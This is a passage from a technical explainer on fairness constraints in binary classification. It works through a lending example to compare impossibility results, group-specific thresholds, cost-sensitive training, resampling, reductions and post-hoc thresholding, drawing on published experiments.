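Unequal error rates can do harm even when precision is equal. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the races by the range of penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a range of one year and ProPublica's false positive rates of 45% and 23%, the difference is about two and a half months.

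In the lending example, each criterion requires the lender to accept a different set of borrowers. The next table gives the most accurate way to satisfy each one. Fractions are averages, because the lender sometimes has to choose at random among people with the same score.

| Requirement | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 51 |
| Equal precision | 65.5 | 30 | 52.1 |
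| Predictive equality | 60 | 46.8 | 54.4 |
| Equality of opportunity | 60 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | 60 | 57 |

Equal precision widens the gap in acceptance rates, because the cheapest way to achieve it is to lend to a few additional doubtful applicants from group A. The other three requirements narrow the gap by different amounts. Equality of opportunity and demographic parity nearly coincide here only because of the particular numbers used.

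Equalized odds is harder to satisfy than any of these. If the lender accepts enough people from group B to match group A's false positive rate of 30%, group B's true positive rate is only 69%, compared with 80% in group A. The lender can equalize both rates only by making worse decisions about group A, for instance by making some of those decisions at random. Hardt and colleagues show that when scores vary continuously, equality of opportunity needs only one fixed threshold for each group, but equalized odds may need randomized thresholds.

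The conflict also exists in the scores, before anyone sets a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked when a score can be calibrated in both groups and also have the same average in both groups among people with the same outcome. In the example, people who would repay average 0.72 in group A and 0.57 in group B, and people who would default average 0.43 in group A and 0.33 in group B.

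Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such a score exists only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short version of the argument uses only averages. Let m₁ be the average score of people who would repay and m₀ that of people who would default, and suppose that both are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p_A = p_A·m₁ + (1 − p_A)·m₀

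p_B = p_B·m₁ + (1 − p_B)·m₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)·(m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone who would repay has a score of 1 and everyone who would default has a score of 0. A score can almost satisfy all the conditions only if the base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect.

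Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) give a compact proof of a broader result in *The Pokémon Theorem*. If base rates differ between groups, a score that carries some information but does not predict perfectly can have at most one of three properties across groups: the same distribution overall, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same repayment rate among people with the same score. They trace the argument to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers studying educational and employment tests found the same incompatibilities.

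Their title refers to a further theorem, which doesn't depend on base rates. If the two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate one that isn't on it. This is a good reason to distrust certificates of fairness, but the theorem guarantees only that some statistic differs between the groups. That statistic could be an odd combination of income and postcode that nobody has a reason to equalize.

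All these results about base rates treat the rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people change their behavior in response to the classifier. It constructs classifiers with equal error rates and equal precision across groups, even when the groups face quite different costs and the decision-maker has different information about each. By Chouldechova's identity, a useful but imperfect classifier can do this only if people's responses equalize the base rates. The result shows that such classifiers can exist, but whether real borrowers would respond strongly enough is an empirical question.

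### The most accurate rule for a given disparity

The lender in the example reached demographic parity by accepting 30 more people from group B. Refusing the 30 people in group A with a score of 0.7 would also have equalized the acceptance rates, but with 63 errors rather than 57. Many rules can produce the same disparity, and a lender who wants to limit disparity needs to know which rule is the most accurate.

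Corbett-Davies and colleagues answered this question for exact parity. Under demographic parity, the lender must accept the same share of each group, so it does best by accepting the highest scores in each, which means a separate threshold for each group. Predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates, also leads to a threshold within each group, because under any other rule the lender could swap applicants to make more good loans at the same false positive rate. For example, accepting one person with a score of 0.4 adds as much to a group's false positive rate as accepting six people with a score of 0.9, so a lender that accepts the one and refuses the six would do better to swap them.

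Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extended the analysis to partial fairness by restating the fairness requirement in terms of misclassification costs. Imagine an observer who sees only the lender's decisions and tries to guess each applicant's group, guessing A for everyone with a loan and B for everyone without one. The observer is wrong about each member of B who gets a loan and each member of A who doesn't. Let r_A and r_B be the acceptance rates, and give the two error rates weights c and 1 − c. The observer's cost is

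c·r_B + (1 − c)·(1 − r_A)

Now suppose that group B's acceptance rate must be at least τ times group A's. With c = 1/(1 + τ), this is the same as requiring the observer's cost to be at least 1 − c:

c·r_B + (1 − c)·(1 − r_A) ≥ 1 − c

c·r_B ≥ (1 − c)·r_A

r_B / r_A ≥ (1 − c)/c = τ

For the four-fifths rule, τ is 0.8 and c is 0.556, so the observer's cost must be at least 0.444. In the example, the observer's cost rises from 0.344 with equal costs to 0.511 after the change. A limit on disparate impact therefore requires that an applicant's group be hard to infer from the lender's decisions.

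The lender then wants its own costs to be low and the observer's to be high. Menon and Williamson minimize the first minus λ times the second, where λ sets how much fairness counts. If the classifier sees the group, the solution is a constant threshold for each one. With α as the lender's ordinary threshold and c as the weight in the observer's problem, the thresholds are

group A: α + λ·(1 − c)

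group B: α − λ·c

The two groups' thresholds are always exactly λ apart. A classifier that can't see the group instead needs a threshold that varies with how likely each applicant is to belong to it. Restating a fairness target as costs is less convenient for a ratio of acceptance rates than for a difference between them, because the weight c depends on the target ratio τ. A designer who changes the target ratio has to adjust c as well as λ, whereas c stays the same for any target difference.

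Zeng and colleagues derived the thresholds from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Under the lemma, a statistician gets the best chance of detecting a real effect within a fixed rate of false alarms by ranking the possible observations by how much detection they offer per unit of false alarm, then selecting from the top until the limit is reached. A lender with a limit on disparity has the same kind of problem, with accuracy in place of detection and disparity in place of false alarms.

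Accepting an applicant with score s instead of refusing saves s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 errors on average. It also changes the gap between the acceptance rates. Let p_a now stand for group a's share of all applicants. An acceptance from group A widens the gap in proportion to 1/p_A, and one from group B narrows it in proportion to 1/p_B. If t is the price that the lender puts on disparity, it should accept people from group A when 2s − 1 > t/p_A and people from group B when 2s − 1 > −t/p_B. The thresholds are therefore

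group A: 1/2 + t/(2p_A)

group B: 1/2 − t/(2p_B)

Raising t from zero never widens the gap or reduces the number of errors, so the best choice is the smallest t that brings the gap within the limit. If the ordinary classifier already meets the limit, t is zero and no errors are added.

In the example each group makes up half of the applicants, so the thresholds are simply 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t. With t = 0.15 they are 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B. Scaled to add up to one, the costs that produce them are:

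| | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.65 |

These costs lead to the same decisions as doubling the cost of false negatives in group B alone, because nobody's score lies between the old and new thresholds. Any t between 0.1 and 0.2 would do the same. Accepting the 30 people from group B raises the error rate by 3 percentage points and closes a gap of 30 points, which adds 0.1 points of error per point of gap closed. Refusing the 30 people from group A with a score of 0.7 would close the same gap but add 0.2 points of error per point. A lender willing to accept up to 0.15 would make the first change but not the second. If its limit were exactly 0.1, it would be indifferent and could accept any number of the 30 people from group B. The theorem avoids such ties by assuming continuous scores, but Zeng and colleagues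 also cover scores that bunch together, where the best rule may require choosing at random among people on the threshold.

Group-specific costs are weights chosen to move the thresholds. The lender loses no more money when a borrower from group A defaults than when one from group B does, and the costs don't measure how much either group suffers from an error.

The threshold shifts further for a smaller group. If group A makes up 80% of applicants and group B 20%, then t = 0.06 raises group A's threshold to about 0.54 and lowers group B's to 0.35, a shift four times as large. One more acceptance raises a small group's acceptance rate more than a large group's, so that acceptance is worth a greater loss of accuracy.

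Under equality of opportunity, accepting a person affects the gap only if that person would repay, so the expected effect is proportional to the score. The same reasoning gives thresholds of 1/(2 − t/q_A) for group A and 1/(2 + t/q_B) for group B, where q_a is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay. In the example, t = 0.12 gives thresholds of 0.63 for group A and 0.39 for group B, and the lender again accepts 60 people from each group.

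Some programs use the log-odds of a score, log(s/(1 − s)), instead of the score s. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, a 2026 paper, restates the thresholds in this form. Each threshold's log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio of the two costs. For t = 0.15, they are +0.62 in group A and −0.62 in group B.

### Equality by refusing more people

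This theory does not favour accepting more people over accepting fewer. Suppose a false positive costs 5 and a false negative 1, as in the German credit data. The threshold is then 5/6, so the lender accepts only applicants with a score of 0.9, 30 from group A and 10 from group B. To accept 30 from group B, it would have to lend to 20 people with a score of 0.7. Each of those loans costs 0.8 units more than a refusal on average, adding 16 units in total. Alternatively, the lender could refuse 20 of the 30 applicants from group A with a score of 0.9. Each refusal costs 0.9 units on average, compared with 0.5 for a loan, so this adds only 8 units in total.

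The way to reach demographic parity at the lowest misclassification cost is therefore to refuse 20 excellent applicants from group A, which benefits nobody in group B. Zeng and colleagues' general formula for unequal costs, α ± t/p_a, leads to the same result. A designer who doesn't want to reach parity by rejecting more people has to add a separate constraint, such as forbidding any increase in a group's threshold.

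In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) measured fairness by comparing the average benefit between groups, with the designer stating how much each outcome helps or harms the people concerned. They proved that the best trade-offs between the decision-maker's gains and such a measure always come from a threshold for each group, but that the threshold may be a maximum, so the decision-maker accepts people below it and refuses those above.

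Suppose a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 0.5 on a default, while a borrower gains 1 by repaying and loses 1 by defaulting. Group A has 50 applicants with a repayment probability of 0.9 and 50 with a probability of 0.6, and fairness requires the group's average benefit to match group B's, which is 0.1 per applicant. The lender can meet this target by accepting 12 or 13 of the stronger applicants, for a profit of about 11, or by accepting all 50 of the weaker ones and none of the stronger, for a profit of 20. The second policy satisfies the requirement exactly, though few people would call it fair. Under demographic parity, equality of opportunity and predictive equality, the best policy always accepts the applicants who score above their group's threshold, not those below it.

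### Why each further cut in disparity costs more

When a lender accepts someone whose score s is below the ordinary threshold of 0.5, it adds 1 − 2s expected errors. That is 0.04 for a score of 0.48, 0.2 for a score of 0.4 and 0.6 for a score of 0.2. A lender that wants to narrow the gap between groups starts with the people closest to the threshold, about whom it is least certain, and then has to accept worse risks.

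The original example doesn't show this because all 30 extra borrowers have the same score. Suppose instead that 10 of them score 0.48, 10 score 0.40 and 10 score 0.32. On average they are as likely to repay as before.

| Accepted from B | Gap in acceptance rates | Expected errors | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 points | 51.0 | |
| 40 | 20 points | 51.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 10 points | 53.4 | 2.0 |
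| 60 | none | 57.0 | 3.6 |

The last ten points add nine times as many errors as the first ten. To reach a ratio of four-fifths, the lender has to accept 48 people from group B, which adds 2 errors. Reaching exact parity adds another 4. Tolerating a small departure from parity can therefore avoid much of the loss in accuracy, if enough people are close to the threshold.

Zeng and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the permitted disparity, so each further cut of the same size in disparity adds at least as many errors as the one before. Suppose that one rule has a gap of 30 points and makes 51 errors, while another has no gap and makes 57. A lender that tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which rule to apply has an average gap of 15 points and makes an average of 54 errors. The best rule for a gap of 15 points can't make more errors than that,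 and in the table's example it makes 52.4. The argument works because both the gap and the number of errors are averages over people. A ratio of acceptance rates doesn't average in this way, and Menon and Williamson caution that their own proof of convexity doesn't cover it. Errors may therefore follow a less regular pattern under the four-fifths ratio when both groups' acceptance rates change.

The loss in accuracy depends on how many decisions change and how far those people's scores are from the threshold. In the example, 30 decisions change and each person's score is 0.1 from the threshold, which gives 2 × 30 × 0.1 = 6 extra errors. Fairness reduces accuracy only a little when the features that predict repayment are weak predictors of group membership, or when the people whose decisions change were borderline cases. It reduces accuracy a lot when the same features predict both, as they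 tend to when base rates are far apart.

The best achievable combinations of accuracy and disparity form the Pareto frontier. According to Wilms and Heitz, the frontier depends on the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group, the costs and the chosen measure of fairness, but not on the training method. They suggest using it in disputes over less discriminatory alternatives. If a lender's model lies well inside the frontier, there is, at least in theory, a rule with a smaller disparity and no more errors. However, the frontier includes rules that use the protected attribute, so a lender may not be free to adopt some of these alternatives.

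Sharma and colleagues estimated the frontier using only scores and group labels. They tested their method on synthetic data, on images labeled by many annotators and on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting incomes from census records. Averaged over five runs, nearly all the existing methods they compared made more errors than the estimated minimum for the same disparity, except for one that optimizes a different lower bound. Several methods exceeded the minimum error even with no fairness requirement, which suggests that some of the accuracy loss that developers attribute to fairness comes from imperfect training. For Adult, the scores came from a simple logistic regression, so the estimated minimum is only as reliable as that model.

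Small groups make the thresholds harder to estimate. The formula for demographic parity divides by the group's share of the population, p_a, so any error in that share carries over to the threshold. Sharma and colleagues give a bound on the sample size that is sufficient, and its leading term grows with the fourth power of 1/p_a. Halving a group's share can therefore raise the bound sixteenfold for a given t and precision.

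## How are the costs chosen and built into a trained model?

Once a lender knows t, the weight it puts on disparity, the formulas give each group's threshold and costs. But the right t depends on how scores are distributed in each group, which the lender learns only by training a model and counting how many applicants it accepts from each group. Developers therefore choose a target, such as a gap in acceptance rates of at most 10 percentage points, and search for costs that meet it. They need training records that include each applicant's group and outcome.

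### Searching for the costs

Zeng and colleagues call their version of this search Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification. Write H_a(t) for group a's threshold at price t. For demographic parity, this is 1/2 + t/(2p_A) in group A and 1/2 − t/(2p_B) in group B. Write c_{a,y} for the cost of misclassifying a member of group a whose true outcome is y. The method sets

false positive: c_{a,0}(t) = H_a(t)

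false negative: c_{a,1}(t) = 1 − H_a(t)

and trains the classifier to minimize the total

R_t = Σ c_{a,y}(t) · P(Ŷ ≠ y, Y = y, G = a)

over both groups and both outcomes. The two costs in each group add up to one, so the usual formula for the threshold gives H_a(t) back again.

The developer starts with t = 0, which makes all the costs equal, and trains one classifier on group A's records and another on group B's. If the gap in acceptance rates is within the target, the search ends. Otherwise, the developer tries the middle of t's possible range, retrains both classifiers, measures the gap again and discards the half of the range that can't contain the answer. This procedure, called bisection, works because in theory raising t can only move the gap in one direction.

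In one version of the lending example, ten members of group B have a score of 0.48, ten have 0.40 and ten have 0.32. The target is a gap of at most 10 points.

| t | Threshold A | Threshold B | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap (A − B) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 30 | raise t |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 100 | −100 | lower t |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 30 | 60 | −30 | lower t |
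| 0.125 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 60 | 50 | 10 | lower t |
| 0.0625 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 60 | 40 | 20 | raise t |

At t = 0.125 the gap already meets the target, but the search continues in case a lower price is enough. It eventually settles just above 0.1, where group B's threshold drops below 0.4. (The pseudocode in the paper has the instructions for raising and lowering t the wrong way round, so a programmer who copied it literally would move away from the target.)

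Every step requires two rounds of training, which is slow for large models, so Zeng and colleagues adjust t during a single training run for neural networks. They train for a quarter of the planned time with equal costs, then update t 15 times at regular intervals, which narrows its range to about 0.00003.

### Resampling the data or moving the thresholds

A developer can get the same effect by changing the training data instead of the costs. In what Zeng and colleagues call Fair Up- and Down-Sampling, the developer resamples each group so that the number of people who repaid is multiplied by 1 − H_a and the number who defaulted by H_a, up to a common factor. An ordinary classifier trained on the new data then sees different odds of repayment. For someone whose true score is s, they are

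[s / (1 − s)] · [(1 − H_a) / H_a]

These odds are better than even exactly when s is above H_a, so the ordinary rule of accepting anyone above 0.5 now accepts anyone whose original score is above H_a.

With t = 0.15, the thresholds in the lending example are 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B. Resampling raises the score of someone from group B from 0.4 to 0.55, so they get a loan, while someone from group A with the same original score drops to 0.26. Resampling also lowers the share of people who repay from 60% to 45% in group A's training data and raises it from 43% to 58% in group B's.

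The resampled data are therefore far from balanced. Zeng and colleagues point out that giving both groups the same repayment rate in the training data doesn't guarantee parity. Real applicants from the two groups still differ in income, credit history and other features, and the classifier responds to those differences.

If the model estimates probabilities, cost-sensitive training shifts its scores in the same way as resampling does. A lender that also uses the scores to set interest rates or predict losses would then use 0.55 as the repayment probability for people who repay 40% of the time. It can recover the original estimate by dividing the odds implied by the shifted score by (1 − H_a)/H_a.

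The third method, the Fair Plug-In Rule, does not change how the model is trained. The developer trains a model once to estimate the probability of repayment, then uses bisection to find the thresholds. Each step only requires counting the people whose estimates exceed the new thresholds, so the search takes little time even for a large model.

Zeng and colleagues proved that all three methods lead to the most accurate classifier for the permitted disparity. The proof concerns the ideal classifier for a known population. With a limited sample and an imperfect model, the methods can give different results.

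### Experiments with the three methods

Zeng and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated data, for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy. They drew 10,000 cases for training and 5,000 for testing, and chose the distributions so that a logistic regression could represent the best classifier. The results for cost-sensitive training under demographic parity were:

| Target gap | Measured gap | Accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
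|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| 0.00 | 0.013 | 0.722 | 0.727 |

Tightening the target from a gap of 0.30 to exact parity lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, and each further reduction in the gap lowered it by more than the one before. Over the same range of targets, enforcing equality of opportunity lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and enforcing predictive equality lowered it by 1.4. The accuracy of the three methods never differed by more than 0.001.

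The remaining gap of 0.013 is close to what chance alone would produce, so it is not a sign that the method failed. Zeng and colleagues report the gap's absolute value, so random differences in either direction count as disparity. With about 1,500 test cases in the smaller group, a classifier with exact parity would show an average gap of about 0.012 by chance.

The methods differed more on real data. Zeng and colleagues trained small neural networks on three standard datasets, Adult, COMPAS and one on law school admissions. The protected attribute was sex in Adult and race in the other two. They repeated each experiment 50 times with different random splits into training and test data. The average gaps in acceptance rates on the test data were:

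| Dataset and target | Resampling | Cost-sensitive training | Thresholding after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Adult, 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| COMPAS, 0 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS, 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS, 0.12 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Law school, 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Thresholding after training came closest to the target in most of these rows. On Adult with a target of zero, cost-sensitive training left an average gap of 0.017 with a standard deviation of 0.020. Since a gap can't be negative, most runs probably came close and a few missed by a wide margin. Thresholding had a standard deviation of 0.004.

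The largest miss was on COMPAS, where cost-sensitive training with a target of 0.06 left a gap of 0.087. The difference from thresholding is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 50 runs reuse the same records and are not fully independent. Adjusting t before the network has settled could cause such errors, because bisection never returns to a range it has discarded. But resampling used the same schedule for adjusting t and reached 0.056, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

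Zeng and colleagues also compared their methods with six others, two for each stage at which a developer can intervene. Among methods that change the data, theirs gave the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity. One of the other two, which aligns the two groups' distributions, never reached parity. The other, which adds synthetic successful cases to the disadvantaged group, lost more accuracy than theirs at every level of disparity.

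Among methods that change training, cost-sensitive classification did better than the two alternatives on COMPAS and about as well on the other datasets. One alternative adds a smooth estimate of the disparity to the training objective, and its accuracy dropped suddenly near parity. The other trains a second model to predict people's groups from the classifier's output and penalizes the classifier when the predictions are correct. This method was less accurate for a given disparity and never came close to parity. The three methods that adjust an already trained model performed about equally well, as expected, since they all estimate the same ideal classifier.

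### A price for each record

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to find the costs with any training program that accepts a separate cost for each record. The method is called a reduction because it turns a fairness requirement into a series of ordinary cost-sensitive problems.

Under demographic parity, the method adds a surcharge δ_a to the cost of accepting anyone from group a, whether or not that person would repay. Weighted by the groups' sizes, the surcharges add up to zero, so a surcharge on one group pays for a discount on the other. If the groups are the same size and the surcharge is 0.3 for group A, the costs are:

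| | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Group A, would default | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Group B, would repay | −0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Group B, would default | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Only the difference in cost between accepting and refusing affects the choice of classifier. Halving the last column gives costs of 0.35 and 0.65 in group A and 0.65 and 0.35 in group B, the same as for t = 0.15. Both approaches therefore give the same thresholds, although Agarwal and colleagues published theirs six years earlier and describe it quite differently.

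Agarwal and colleagues find the surcharges by treating the problem as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier to minimize the total cost, and the other sets the surcharges and gains when the classifier violates the fairness requirement. In each round, the program trains a classifier at the current surcharges, compares each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate, and raises the surcharge for any group above it. The program stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing strategy. For equalized odds, the surcharge also depends on whether the person repaid.

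The result is a randomized classifier, which picks one of the classifiers from the successive rounds at random for each applicant and applies it. It can meet a target that no single classifier meets, just as the lender in the earlier example got an average gap of 15 points by tossing a coin between two rules. But it may also give different answers to two applicants with identical records, or to one person who applies twice.

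A lender who objects to this can instead try a grid of surcharges and keep the best single classifier. With two groups, demographic parity requires one number, since the surcharge for one group determines the other. With four groups it requires three numbers, and equalized odds requires six, which Agarwal and colleagues think would take too much computation to search. Their approach also can't enforce calibration or equal precision, because those conditions compare people the classifier has selected.

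The reduction was tested on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 records, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. It matched or beat three older methods, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Relabeling, which changes the recorded outcomes of borderline cases before training, often lost more accuracy than necessary. Reweighting, which gives records different weights, avoided that unnecessary loss but often left a large disparity. Thresholding after training removed the disparity but sometimes made more errors than the reduction. Nearly all the methods reduced disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, except on a Dutch census dataset, where they lost more.

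### A separate classifier for each group

Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification trains a classifier for each group, while the reductions approach usually trains one for everybody. The choice matters most for simple models. Suppose frequent job changes predict default in group A but repayment in group B, where many people work on short, well-paid contracts. A single linear model gives job changes the same weight for everyone, so it can't fit both groups. Adding group membership as an input doesn't help, because it only shifts all of a group's scores by the same amount.

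Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) proved in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* that, for linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, there are populations in which the best shared classifier has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than the best pair of separate classifiers, one for each group. In such a population, any shared classifier serves at least one group much worse than a different classifier of the same type would. This is a worst case, and real groups seldom differ so much.

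Their alternative is to train several classifiers for each group, each accepting a different number of people, and then choose the combination with the lowest joint loss, which is the number of errors plus a penalty for disparity. In the original lending example, one combination has 51 errors and a gap of 30 points, and another has 57 errors and no gap. If each point of the gap counts as 0.1 errors, the first combination has the lower loss, at 54 against 57. If each point counts as 0.3 errors, the second does, at 57 against 60.

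For each number of people who could be accepted from a group, the developer needs to try only the classifier with the fewest errors, as long as the joint loss never falls when errors increase. This is because, among classifiers that accept the same number of people from the group, the one with the fewest errors also has the fewest false positives and the fewest false negatives.

Training a separate classifier for each group leaves less data for each one, which hurts small groups most. Dwork and colleagues reduce this problem with transfer learning, which lets a small group's classifier also learn from the other groups' records. They tested the approach on 47 public datasets and found that it improved results much more often than it worsened them. However, they had no real protected attributes and instead used the first two-valued feature in each dataset, so the experiments are better evidence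 about accuracy in general than about the method's effects on groups defined by race or sex.

### Several protected attributes

A lender that balances acceptance rates by race and by sex may still treat combinations of the two very differently. Suppose that four groups of equal size have these acceptance rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 40% | 60% |
| Black applicants | 60% | 40% |

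The acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but Black women's rate is 20 points lower than Black men's. Equal rates across all four combinations of race and sex would guarantee equal rates by race and by sex, but the reverse isn't true.

Zeng and colleagues extended their formula for exact demographic parity to any number of groups. Each group has its own term t_a and a threshold of 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), and the terms add up to zero. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, Yang, Huang and Chang (2026) cover targets that allow some disparity, measured as a difference or a ratio. They treat each combination of attributes as a group and adjust the costs separately for each. As with two groups, this produces one threshold per group if the classifier takes the applicant's group as an input, and costs that vary from person to person if it doesn't.

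Yang and colleagues tested cost-sensitive training and thresholding on Adult and COMPAS, with sex, race or both as protected attributes. Their methods usually lost less accuracy for a given disparity than the reductions approach and two recent thresholding methods. Their cost-sensitive version often did better than their thresholding version, by a larger margin on COMPAS, but the cost-sensitive version tested by Zeng and colleagues had trouble reaching its target disparity on that dataset. These findings are compatible because a method can lose little accuracy for a given disparity and still be hard to set to a particular disparity.

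The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups, so a dataset of 1,000 people has an average of 25 in each. Yang and colleagues choose their adjustments by trying a grid of values for every group. With only four groups and 21 values for each, a full grid has 194,481 combinations. They suggest more efficient searches for larger problems, but these don't solve the problem of having too little data in each group.

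### Neural networks

In *Advancing Equal Opportunity Fairness and Group Robustness through Group-Level Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning*, Sulaiman, Mahmoud and Roy (2025) added group-level costs to the training of large image and text models. They penalized a network whenever a positive example failed to score higher than a negative one by a set margin. They applied the penalty across the whole dataset and again within each group, so that larger groups didn't outweigh a small group's errors.

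In one experiment, an 18-layer network was trained to recognize wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the protected attribute. The training set had about 163,000 images, and wavy hair appeared in 45% of the images of women and 14% of the images of men. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with a method that penalizes differences in true positive rates. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

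| | Area under ROC curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.858 | 0.148 |
| Penalty on true positive rates | 0.782 | 0.186 |
| Group-level costs | 0.844 | 0.335 |
| Group-level costs, recalibrated | 0.844 | 0.204 |

Group-level costs hardly affected the ranking of the images, but they made the probabilities very inaccurate. The network's Brier score was 0.335 (lower is better), whereas giving every image a score of 0.5 would produce 0.25. Sulaiman and colleagues then recalibrated the network by dividing the log-odds of every score by the same constant. This improved the Brier score to 0.204, only slightly better than the 0.22 or so produced by scoring every image at about 0.32, the overall frequency of wavy hair. The standard threshold of 0.5 is useless for such a model, so they chose a new one from the data.

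Costs can also have no effect on a very large network, because they influence training only through errors. If a network classifies every training record correctly, its total cost is zero whatever cost is assigned to each error, so changing those costs doesn't make any other classifier better. In the lending example, this network would accept exactly the people who repaid, 60 in group A and 43 in group B, and a search for t would find the same 17-point gap at every positive set of costs. Resampling wouldn't help either, since a network that fits every record also fits the duplicates.

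Developers can limit the problem by stopping training early or penalizing complexity, so that the network still makes training errors for the costs to weight. They should also measure disparity on records not used in training. Zeng and colleagues estimate it on the training data during their search, which is reasonable for their networks of 32 hidden units but risky for a network that can memorize those data. Thresholding avoids the main difficulty because a developer can use new records to set the thresholds after training, but the scores must still rank those new applicants well.

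### When is thresholding enough?

Thresholding is simple, so Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether the other methods are needed, using about 11,000 models. Their main data came from five prediction tasks based on a US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. For each task, they trained 20 combinations of model and fairness method, with 50 settings for each combination. They measured fairness by equalized odds across four racial groups.

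Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to thresholding in two ways. First, researchers usually required exact equality from thresholding but allowed other methods some disparity, and exact equality lowers accuracy more. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted disparity. Second, researchers had compared methods that started from models of different quality, so a method could look better just because its underlying scores were better.

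To separate the scores from the fairness method, Cruz and Hardt reversed the adjustment, a step they call unprocessing. For each model trained for fairness, they measured the quality of its scores by choosing the group thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They then selected the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of disparity. On every dataset, this model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of error. The game-based version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

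Fairness methods did sometimes produce better scores. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best scores was trained with a fairness method, in one case the grid version of the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt suggest that additional computing time may explain part of this. After training, thresholds could be used to balance the groups.

Cruz and Hardt's result applies to large tabular datasets, on which boosted decision trees probably estimate probabilities almost as well as possible. Hardt and colleagues had earlier proved that thresholding is close to optimal when the estimates are that good. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they acknowledge that theorists have constructed examples in which thresholding does badly. COMPAS has fewer than 8,000 records, so models trained on it estimate probabilities less reliably, which may be why Yang and colleagues found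 an advantage for cost-sensitive training there.

There is little other independent evidence. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, note that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. They also argue that no general ranking of methods is possible, because the right definition of fairness depends on the setting.

Poor calibration is the main danger for thresholding, and measuring the disparity won't reveal it. In the original lending example, suppose the model gives a score of 0.25 to the 30 people in group B who would repay 40% of the time. To accept them, the lender would need t to be at least 0.25. But at t = 0.2 the threshold for group A reaches 0.7, and the lender starts refusing the 30 people in group A who have that score. The search stops there, at exact parity, with 30 people accepted from each group. The lender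 would pass an audit of its acceptance rates, but it makes 63 errors instead of the 57 that correct scores would allow, and nobody in group B has gained a loan.

Cost-sensitive training can do better than thresholding if the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. A logistic regression may fit the average applicant well and still be wrong about people close to a new threshold. Retraining with group-specific costs changes the fit as well as the cutoff, so it may rank those people more accurately, whereas thresholding can't change the order of applicants within a group. With enough training data, a more flexible model might solve the same problem without group-specific costs.

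Small groups are a problem for every method. Agarwal and colleagues give a guarantee for typical models in which the possible departure from parity shrinks with the square root of the number of training records from the group, so a group with a quarter as many records has twice the possible departure. If a lender tests its model on 100 people from a group and accepts half of them, the standard error of that acceptance rate is 5 percentage points. A search could tune t until the measured gap was below 1 point, but the gap among the next 100 applicants could easily be 10 points.

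## Can outcomes be balanced without using group membership at decision time?

A lender that applies a separate threshold to each group has to know each applicant's group when it decides. With a group-blind classifier, the developer uses the protected attribute in training to measure the disparity and set the misclassification costs, but the finished model doesn't take it as an input.

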